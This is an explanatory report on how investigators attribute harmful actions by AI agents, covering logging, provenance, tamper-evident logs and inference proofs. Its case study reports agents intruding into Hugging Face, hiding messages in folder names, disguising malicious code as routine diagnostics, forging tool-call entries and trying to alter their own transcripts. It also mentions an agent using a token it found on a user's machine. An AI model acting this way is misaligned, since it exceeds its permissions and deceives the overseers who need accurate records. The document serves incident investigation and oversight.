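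*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) develops the idea and applies it to instances of a system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. It compares them to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of its type. Identifying the instance matters for attribution because an identifier for "the support agent" would be the same in hundreds of sessions, while an identifier for the instance could lead the cloud host to the session that deleted the records. Chan et al. consider identifiers most justified where an AI system could have a large impact, for example when it makes financial transactions or contacts people.

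An identifier is useful to outsiders only if they can look it up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The cloud host might not be able to interpret a local identifier such as "agent 4471". A global identifier would direct the host to the software company, whose systems could then translate it into the local one.

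A later scheme, *AICID* (2026), gives a permanent identifier to each AI system that contributes to scientific papers. Its public record must contain the agent's name and type, the base model and version, the human operator and the agent's published work. This would identify the operator, but it is less suited to explaining a particular action, because one identifier can cover many runs and the required fields do not include the prompt, tools or permissions. If the operator switches models without updating the record, the model field will also be wrong.

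*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that criminals could steal agents' identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. It also doubts that identifiers could be extended to all software. If ordinary programs lack them, a visitor without an identifier could be a person, a script or an agent whose operator chose not to declare it. Operators who intend harm have a reason to omit the identifier, so these schemes will mostly help attribute accidental harm.

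### Delegation tokens

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not on whose authority. A delegation token can record both. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, provides a format with one field for the person or organisation whose authority is being used and another for the party acting for them.

In the clinic's case, this could work as follows:

1. The receptionist logs in and asks support to merge the duplicates.
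2. The company's authorisation server issues a signed token. It identifies the receptionist as the source of authority and the support agent's session as the actor, allows edits to this one account and expires after an hour.
3. The agent sends the token with each command.
4. The database checks the signature and the permitted actions, then logs both identities with the command.

If the support agent hands the task to a second agent, the server can issue a new token that nests the first agent's identity inside the second's. An investigator can then trace the chain from the database back to the receptionist. The token in this example would also have prevented the harm, because it allowed edits but not deletions.

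A token proves what someone authorised, which may differ from what they intended. If a malicious email causes the agent to edit the wrong records, the commands will still carry a valid token with the receptionist's name, so the company needs the assembled prompt to find out where the instruction came from. Anyone who steals the token can also use it until it expires, unless the system ties it to a secret that only the agent's machine holds.

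### Linking records in a provenance graph

The evidence for one action may be spread across several runs. Suppose the support agent deleted the records on Saturday because of a memory note written during a run in March. A log of Saturday's run shows that the agent read the note, but not where the note came from. A provenance graph can connect the two runs.

The World Wide Web Consortium published a standard for such graphs, W3C PROV, in 2013. It has three kinds of node. Entities are things such as files or prompts, activities are processes such as a model call, and agents are whoever bears some responsibility for an activity, whether people, organisations or software. Links between nodes record, for example, that an activity used an entity or generated it. The investigator could follow them back from the deletion:

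- Model call 14 generated the deletion command.
- Model call 14 used the prompt assembled at that step.
- That prompt was partly derived from the memory note.
- A billing run in March generated the note.
- The company's billing agent carried out that run on behalf of an accounts clerk.

According to *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, general provenance tools do not connect prompts, responses and decisions to the rest of a workflow. *PROV-AGENT* extends W3C PROV to cover them and provides open-source software that captures this information in near real time, partly through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. It addresses scientific work in which one agent's mistake can become another's input, and its evaluation covered systems spread over several facilities.

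A graph of this kind is only as complete as the channels it monitors. On July 8, OpenAI's agents began passing messages by writing them into folder names in Artifactory. Software that tracked only the official messages between agents would not have recorded these links.

The links also show what was available to the agent, not what influenced it. If the prompt at step 14 contained 60 pieces of text, the graph will connect all 60 to the deletion. The investigator can use the graph to choose which pieces to test, but has to rerun the agent without a piece to find out whether it made a difference.

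### What standard monitoring software records

Few companies will design a record from scratch, so what they keep largely depends on the defaults of common monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's format records each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a set of fields. The full list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* covers much of the minimum record. It has fields for the agent and its version, the conversation, both model names, the sampling settings, the instructions, the messages, the tool definitions, and each tool's arguments and results.

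Most fields are optional in OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions. A tool that follows them must record the type of operation and the provider for every agent call, as well as the agent's name, the conversation and the requested model when it has them. The conventions recommend recording the name of the model that answered and most of the sampling settings. Instructions, messages, and tool arguments and results are opt-in. OpenTelemetry says that software should not capture model instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive.

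With the default settings, the software company would therefore probably have a run identifier, a model version and a span showing that the agent called "delete_records". It would not have the model's input or the filter that the agent passed to the tool. Without the filter, the trace would not show whether the agent asked to delete two duplicates or everything.

The list has no field for what the agent's credential allowed, which safeguards were active or who delegated the task. A company can add its own fields, but other companies' software may not be able to interpret them. The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these definitions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by August 21. A recorded seed is limited evidence because OpenTelemetry describes it only as making the same result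 "more likely".

What gets recorded also depends on where a company installs the recording software. Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that many applications can use to reach models. He points out that a gateway can record only the traffic passing through it, so it misses planning, local tools and any call that bypasses it. For a full record, the company must also monitor the scaffold.

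### What to report and what to keep

Companies have good reasons not to publish full records. The clinic's transcripts contain patients' details, and tool results may include passwords that would make the log worth stealing. Prompts and scaffolding code may be trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask.

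They sort the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The following table gives the main items in each.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or only the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
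| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version; settings that are safe to share | Training and design documents, a log of changes for each version, and secure access to the system |
| Tools | Each tool's identity, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent did with it, what came back, any errors, and how the agent gained access |

The last item in the table would have been useful in the PocketOS case, where the agent found a powerful access token on the user's machine. A record that listed only the token's permissions would not have shown whether someone had given the agent the token.

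A redacted log may omit the cause of an action. Suppose one of the clinic's patients has the surname Test, and the agent deleted the account because it mistook the records for dummy data. A report that replaced every surname with a code would hide the reason for the deletion, so someone has to keep the unredacted log under restricted access.

Ezell and colleagues expect system prompts to help identify only system factors, meaning problems in the agent's design and training. This seems too narrow, because system prompts can also help identify what they call cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction. An investigator who has not read the system prompt can't tell whether the agent misunderstood it or followed it exactly.

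Even good documentation may not show why a model's behavior changed. OpenAI knew what it had changed in GPT-4o, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together made the model more flattering. Investigators can use a log of changes to list possible causes, but they still have to test them.

There is little evidence yet about which records investigations need most often. Ezell and colleagues derived their list from their framework of possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent".

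### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for their data not to be stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that the company can extend when an investigation begins, and longer storage where the risk is higher, such as when an agent can buy things through a user's account.

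Short retention periods suit incidents that someone notices quickly. The clinic noticed its loss within three days, but Anthropic found unauthorised access from April only when it reviewed its evaluation runs in late July. If a 30-day retention limit had applied to those runs, the earliest transcripts would have been deleted by then.

Companies can save space and protect customers' privacy by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. Identifiers, versions, settings and hashes take up little space and reveal less about customers, so a company might keep them for years and delete the full text after some months. The company can't recover deleted text from a hash, but it can use the hash to check whether a copy found elsewhere is identical. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and keeping only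 a reference to it in the monitoring data. Engineers can then see the timings without seeing, for example, patients' messages.

Some monitoring systems save money by keeping only a random sample of operations. This works well for measuring average speed, but at a sampling rate of 1%, the run that deleted the clinic's records would have a 99% chance of going unrecorded. A company that samples should still keep the full record of any run that includes a destructive command, because the cause may lie many steps earlier.

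### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

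None of the three duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

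Many agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that merges duplicate records for a clinic's software supplier is probably not in any of the listed fields, even though it can destroy medical records.

Where Article 12 does apply, it mostly sets purposes for the logs instead of listing fields. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, companies have to decide for themselves whether they need to record the assembled prompt or a pinned version. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering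 guide, suggests logging each use of the model and keeping records that trace the model back to its training data.

The usual technical logs may not be enough even for the act's own purposes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions miss many serious failures in work that people and AI share, which arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a log might show that an employee approved the clinic's deletion without showing what the confirmation screen displayed. The argument supports recording delegation and safeguards in more detail, but it rests on an interpretation of the law that no court has settled.

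### When the evidence is missing

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives companies another reason to keep records. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

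People who claim compensation must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they rarely have the records to do so. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

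Under Article 10, the court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

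A company that kept no logs to try to avoid the first presumption would be taking a risk. Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal, but the claimant could still rely on the rule about excessive difficulties, and the company would have nothing to rebut it with. The directive's recitals also say that a product breaks a mandatory safety rule if it lacks the means to log its operation where the law requires them. From December 2027, the AI Act will require those means for many high-risk systems.

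The clinic could not claim under the directive, which allows only natural persons to claim and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract with the software company or on national law. A patient could have a claim if a physiotherapist injured them because the record of a recent operation had disappeared.

Even if that patient won, the court could have presumed that the support agent was defective without deciding whether the fault lay in the model, the prompt or the deletion tool. The presumption determines which party is disadvantaged by the missing evidence, but an engineer repairing the agent still needs the record to find the fault.

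## How far can the records be trusted?

Suppose the software company did keep a record, and it shows that the support agent sent the command that emptied the clinic's account. The clinic still has reason to be cautious, because entries may be missing or may have been false from the start, an analyst may have misread the record, or someone may have changed it afterwards. Each problem needs its own check. For example, a record that nobody has changed since Saturday can still have gaps.

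Wijk and colleagues measured how good their records were, which makes their investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion unusually informative about these problems. Besides the roughly 1,300 transcripts, they had a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Finding out what is missing

During their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. They first tried their check of 100 random messages on this selection. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. Without this test, a reader of the 285 long, detailed transcripts would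 have had little reason to suspect that most of the activity was missing.

A search for known signs of an incident tends to find the parts that investigators already know about. OpenAI then used a simpler search, for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board, which brought the collection to about 1,300. When Wijk and colleagues repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more only to an agent. They could not attribute the last one. Some of the six came from agents whose transcripts ended too early. Others came from an agent whose container (its isolated workspace) had reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from the transcript. In its reasoning text, that agent mentioned finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

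This result is the basis for their estimate that the agents in the collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. However, the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of the board's activity. For the rest, an investigator may know which agent wrote a message but be unable to see what led to it.

Samples of 100 leave some uncertainty. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the collection, a sample would contain at most one such message about 4% of the time. The sample therefore supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%". A result of 93 successes out of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the loss from resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with that range.

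The test covers only what reached the board, but agents also exchanged messages elsewhere in Artifactory and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully.

An ordinary company can run a similar test if someone else has counted the same events. If the model's provider billed the company for 41 calls by the support agent that weekend and the log contains 40, the log is missing one. Numbering the entries in order also reveals deletions, but not events that never reached the program that assigns the numbers.

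### Entries that were never accurate

About 7% of the transcripts contained false tool-call entries, although all those that Wijk and colleagues found were small and easy to spot. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the agent could influence the program that recorded its actions. The cloud host's list of the commands it received is harder for the agent to influence than a log kept on the agent's own machine.

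Even a record outside the agent's control can contain the agent's false statements. One of OpenAI's agents submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which made it look like routine testing. Hugging Face's system would have correctly recorded that someone submitted a change with that title, but the title misdescribed the change.

Recorded times can be wrong without anyone intending it. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so the investigators estimated when each action happened. They searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and spaced the actions evenly between those moments. To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from the known times on either side, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median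 error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

This test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, which makes the times near them easy to estimate. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their figures were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten where they had estimated it. The estimates are accurate enough to show that the attack grew on the afternoon of July 11, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart. The reconstruction also placed one event before the message board existed, and the investigators suspect that the time, the order of the transcript or their interpretation of the event was wrong.

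### Mistakes by AI analysts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could not have read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided. These AI analysts searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, traced messages to their authors and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but often had to accept the results without checking them.

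The investigators found several errors, some only after a long delay. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An automated search missed several examples of the behaviour it was meant to find. The wording of a question also strongly affected the results. Using a narrow definition, the investigators estimated that at least 20% of agents had shown an interest in altering their own transcripts, but a looser definition raised the estimate to about 50%.

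The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The analyst that described the disguised code submission did not make clear that the submission was malicious. A second, asked to review the same event, suggested that the first might have exaggerated how concerning it was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the intrusion, so the investigators had to consider whether it might mislead them deliberately. They found no case of this but were not confident they would have noticed one.

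Even a fairly accurate search can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 13 of 1,300 transcripts contain the behaviour, and an AI analyst finds 12 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 76 transcripts, and 64 of those will be mistakes. A person who reads all 76 can remove the mistakes but will not find the one the analyst missed, so someone should also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

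Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say they could not have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI. Anyone who relies on such an analysis should therefore ask for the passages behind each important claim, so that a person can read them.

### How to detect later changes

The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board but never saw one succeed. They couldn't rule out that some had, because by July 19 agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20.

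Hashes can detect such changes, because even a tiny change to a text gives it a different hash. With a good hash function, written H below, nobody knows how to find a second text with the same hash. Suppose the software company's log has three entries:

- E₁: The agent reads the clinic's request.
- E₂: The agent calls the deletion tool with an empty filter.
- E₃: The tool reports that it deleted 412 records.

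In a hash chain, each new hash covers the previous hash as well as the new entry:

h₁ = H(E₁), h₂ = H(h₁, E₂), h₃ = H(h₂, E₃).

If an employee later changes the filter in E₂ to "duplicates only", h₂ changes, and so does h₃. Anyone who kept the original h₃ can recalculate the chain and see that the log no longer matches. They can also tell if someone removed E₃, because the chain then ends at h₂. But if only the company has h₃, the employee can recalculate h₂ and h₃ after the change, and the new chain will look consistent.

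To check E₂ against h₃, the clinic would need h₁ and the full text of every later entry, which might include other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. Let a, b and c be the hashes of E₁, E₂ and E₃. The final hash, called the root, is

root = H(H(a, b), c).

The company can now prove that E₂ is in the log by giving the clinic E₂, a and c. The clinic calculates b from E₂, combines it with a, combines the result with c and compares the answer with the root. It never sees E₁ or E₃. The company should add random characters to each entry before hashing it, or someone could guess a short entry and test the guess against the hash. The proof stays small as the log grows. For a million entries, it needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

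A Merkle tree also makes it easy to check that a log has only grown. After two entries, the root was H(a, b). Anyone who kept that value can combine it with c to get the new root, which confirms that E₁ and E₂ have not changed.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

The company can sign each root with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so the company cannot easily deny having issued the root. But the company could sign roots for two different versions of the log and show one version to the clinic and the other to a court. Anyone who stole the key could do the same.

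An outside witness makes this much harder. The witness receives each new root, checks that it extends the last one and stores it with the time. If the clinic and the court have been given different logs, they will find out when they both compare their roots with the witness's. Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses Merkle trees and independent monitoring in a similar way.

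The witness can only protect entries that exist when it receives a root. A company that sends one root a day has up to a day to rewrite an entry unnoticed. In the Hugging Face case, a root given to an outsider on July 13 would have shown whether the messages up to that date had changed by the time OpenAI copied the board a week later. It could also have helped with the transcripts, which OpenAI told the investigators were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction but had no independent way to confirm this.

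The hash, the signature and the witness do not make a log entry accurate. If the tool deleted 412 records but reported that it had merged them, these safeguards will preserve the false report. They also cannot reveal an action that was never logged.

### Hardware attestation

The company's log may name the right model version, but the clinic has to rely on the company's word, or its provider's, that this version produced the command. Hardware attestation replaces some of that trust with trust in a chip, which contains a private key certified by its manufacturer. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software the server loads and signs the result. If that software also hashes the model's weights and signs each output together with the prompt and the weights' hash, an outsider can check which weights the software used.

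This assumes that the manufacturer is trustworthy, that nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the protected memory, and that the software does what its published description claims. Someone must also know which hash belongs to which model. Anyone can calculate the hash of an open-weight model, but the developer has to provide it for a closed one.

### Checking a model's output by recalculating it

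A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can check an output without special hardware. The obvious method is to run the model again on the same input, but small differences in how computers round numbers can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely next token.

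Karvonen and colleagues' first method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token departs from what the trusted copy would have chosen. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed, which fixes the noise used in sampling. Each possible token t then gets a score

z(t) = ℓ(t) + T × g(t),

where ℓ(t) is the model's own score for the token, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and g(t) is the noise. The software picks the token with the highest z. The verifier calculates z with its own copy and subtracts the score of the provider's token from the highest score. The difference is zero if they agree, small if rounding changed a close decision and usually large if another model wrote the token. The verifier then averages the differences over many tokens.

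Other methods compare activations, the numbers that a model calculates internally. In TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a compact record of the 128 largest activations from the model's last hidden layer, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because they are less sensitive to rounding. The verifier runs the whole text through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the resulting activations with the record. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection.

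Ong and colleagues report no errors in their tests, which covered different models, altered system prompts and some changes in numerical precision. But they warn that small edits to a prompt and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save money). Their own methods also have trouble with small changes. For one model running on mixed hardware, Token-DiFR's standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although another way of combining the scores could.

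Activation methods have a more serious weakness for attribution. They show that the model could have produced the activations by reading a text, but not that it wrote the text. Suppose an employee of the software company deleted the clinic's records and wanted to blame the agent. The employee could type the deletion command into a transcript, run the real model over it and store the resulting activations, which would be valid. Token-DiFR would probably detect this, because the model would have generated different tokens.

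Providers can save money by having only some of their outputs checked. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to check work from computers its developers did not control, describes checks up to 100 times faster than generation and suggests checking a random sample. If a verifier checks 5% of batches, a provider that cheats on 100 batches has a 0.6% chance of escaping every check. But a single false batch has a 95% chance of escaping, so random checks provide little evidence about one incident, and investigators need the stored evidence for that run.

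A single command may also be too short to test. Token-DiFR needs hundreds of tokens to detect even fairly heavy quantization, while a deletion command may have only 40.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier confirm a calculation without repeating it or having the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to produce for large models. Ong and colleagues estimated that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to produce proofs for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for each token.

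*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole sequence at once. On one graphics processor, a proof for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model costs about 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and repeated proofs would gradually reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends them for open-weight models.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights and works on a model with about 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token, but an optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Unlike Sable, FlashProve does not check random sampling.

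The table compares the main methods. Except for Sable and FlashProve, all of them need a verifier with a trusted copy of the model.

| Method | Cost | Reported reliability | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | No extra work for the provider | Detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens; subtler changes can take 1,000–5,000 | Needs a shared random seed |
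| Activation-DiFR | Usually a few bytes per token | Detects 4-bit quantization within about 2–4 tokens | Does not show that the model wrote the text |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | No errors in its developers' tests | Does not show that the model wrote the text |
| Sable | 92.5 seconds and a 134.8 MiB proof for 4,096 tokens | An attempt to pass off a false proof has a theoretical chance of about 2⁻¹⁰³ | Can reveal closed weights |
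| FlashProve | About 18.8 MB per request | Mathematical proof checked by computer; the program itself only tested | Checks one token by default |

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation by proving less at a time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the model's activations with a Merkle tree and then reveal those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof, but each check covers only part of the calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a layer separately and keeps every proof under 4 KB, but its reported tests use layers much narrower than those in current large models. Full proofs are still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the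 smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of context.

Exact proofs also require changing the model slightly. Sable replaces the usual arithmetic with whole numbers, and the resulting model's preferred next token matches the original's in only 86.3% of positions. A company could use Sable to prove what its model did in a past incident only if it was already running the whole-number version and had kept the prompt and the random seed. It could then produce the proof afterward, because the same inputs always give the same output. The prompt might still be too long. In the earlier example of a prompt that grows with each step, it would reach 25,500 tokens by step 14, while Solberg tested sequences of up to 16,384.

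### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof establishes only that certain weights, given a certain prompt and seed, produce a certain output, not that the agent received that prompt on Saturday. A dishonest company could write a new prompt instructing the model to repeat a deletion command. It could then generate a valid proof and present it as a record of the incident. A witnessed hash of the original prompt would expose the substitution.

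The output of a model call is also just text. The scaffold controls whether the command runs, and it might change the command's filter first or send the command to the wrong account. The tool might then fail, or delete more than the command requested. To connect the output to the missing records, an investigator needs evidence from the systems that received the command.

### Why several parties' records are stronger together

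In the clinic's case, each party can confirm a different part of what happened. The clinic has its original request, which the investigator can compare with the prompt in the company's transcript. The cloud host has the command it received, which should match the command in the transcript. The clinic's last data export can show which records existed before the command arrived. If the company altered its transcript, it would have to make the changes agree with records it does not control.

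Matching details can be strong evidence that two logs describe the same event. Suppose the host received the deletion command at 02:14:07 on Saturday. An unrelated entry at a random moment in the 48-hour weekend would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of falling within five seconds of that time. If the company's log had 100 such entries, the chance that at least one fell that close would be about 1 in 170. The chance that an unrelated entry would also match the command's text and account number is much smaller.

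Agreement between records is weaker evidence if one party copied from another. The host may have the same run identifier as the company only because the company sent it with the command. If the company sees the host's log before handing over its own, it can also adjust its entries to match. To prevent this, each party can give the investigator a hash of its records before anyone sees the others'.

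In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's records agreed with each other and with Hugging Face's account. Comparing the message board with the transcripts revealed gaps, but both came from OpenAI. Hugging Face said it cut off the agents on July 13, and the transcripts also show them losing access then. This second agreement is a better check on OpenAI's honesty, though it covers only one event.

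Disagreements between records can be just as useful. If the cloud host received two deletion commands and the company's transcript contains only one, either the transcript is incomplete or someone else was using the same credential. An investigator with only the transcript would not know about the second command.

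## When behaviour changes, is the model, the prompt or the serving system responsible?

Suppose the software company's support agent works for 2,000 clinics, and in one week dozens of them complain that it has started deleting things it shouldn't. The company now has to explain why a kind of action has become more common, which is a different problem from explaining one command. Users of commercial AI services often notice such changes, and several developers have published post-mortems (accounts of a failure and its causes).

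A change to any part of the agent, from its weights to its serving system, could make harmful deletions more common. So could a change in what users request. If many clinics begin a year-end clean-up, the agent will receive more risky requests and make more mistakes, even though it hasn't changed.

Real services have shown the same symptom for different reasons. In August 2025, some of Anthropic's models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces to misconfigured servers. That autumn, OpenAI's coding agent Codex sometimes switched languages in mid-sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes this to a bug in software that restricts which tokens the model can choose. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and xAI blamed Grok's instructions. Days later a newer model,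 Grok 4, gave the same name when asked for its surname. According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the model had searched the web and found a meme about the name.

Users who know only the product's name can't tell whether the model, the prompt or the serving system caused a change in behaviour, and they may not know that any of these has changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. OpenAI gave no advance notice of the update that made the model flatter users, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Without an announcement, users don't know the date of the change, which they need to compare behaviour before and after it.

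### Two updates in one week

Suppose the support agent does something harmful in 1% of its runs. On Monday, the company switches to a new model version and introduces a new prompt, and both reach every customer at once. Over the following week the rate is 3%. At 10,000 runs a week, harmful runs have risen from 100 to 300, which is far too many for chance. (At 200 runs a week they would have risen from 2 to 6, which could easily be chance.)

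The table gives the rate that four explanations predict for each combination of model and prompt.

| Explanation | Both old | New prompt, old model | Old prompt, new model | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| The prompt alone | 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Each adds one point | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Only the combination | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The company has observed only "both old" and "both new", and all four explanations predict the same rates for those two combinations, so another month of data would not help identify the cause.

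A staggered release would have separated the effects of the two updates. Suppose the company had given the new prompt to a random half of its customers a week before it changed the model. If the rate among those customers was 3% that week, the prompt alone would be responsible. If it was 2%, each update would add a percentage point. If it was 1%, the cause would be either the new model alone or its combination with the new prompt. To tell these apart, the company would then release the new model to everyone and let each half keep its prompt. If the rate among customers with the old prompt rose to 3%, the model alone would be the cause, and if it stayed at 1%, the combination would be.

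About 770 independent runs in each half would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 3%. It should assign whole clinics to a half, because memory notes written under one prompt could otherwise affect runs under the other. Runs from the same clinic resemble each other, so the company would need more than 770 per half. Comparing the halves over the same period helps separate the update's effect from outside events. A year-end clean-up, for example, would raise the rate in both halves, but in a comparison of one week with the next it would look like an effect of the update.

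If both updates are out, the company can roll one back. If the model alone were responsible, restoring the old prompt would leave the rate at 3%. A fall to 1% would mean the new prompt was necessary for the rise, though the new model may have been necessary too. But the rate could also fall because the clean-up had ended, or stay high because notes written under the new prompt were still in memory.

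The company can also run all four combinations on a fixed set of test tasks, without exposing customers to them. This is fast, but it can reveal only differences that appear on those tasks.

### Three changes to Claude Code

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and added a line to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code. The line told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method known as ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the drop could occur without the new weights. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. It had tested the line for several weeks before release and found no decline;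 the drop appeared only when it ran a broader set of tests.

Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because reasoning at high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort slightly reduced the model's intelligence. The company reversed the change on April 7, after users objected.

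The other change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again on every later turn of that session. The agent kept working without that record, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

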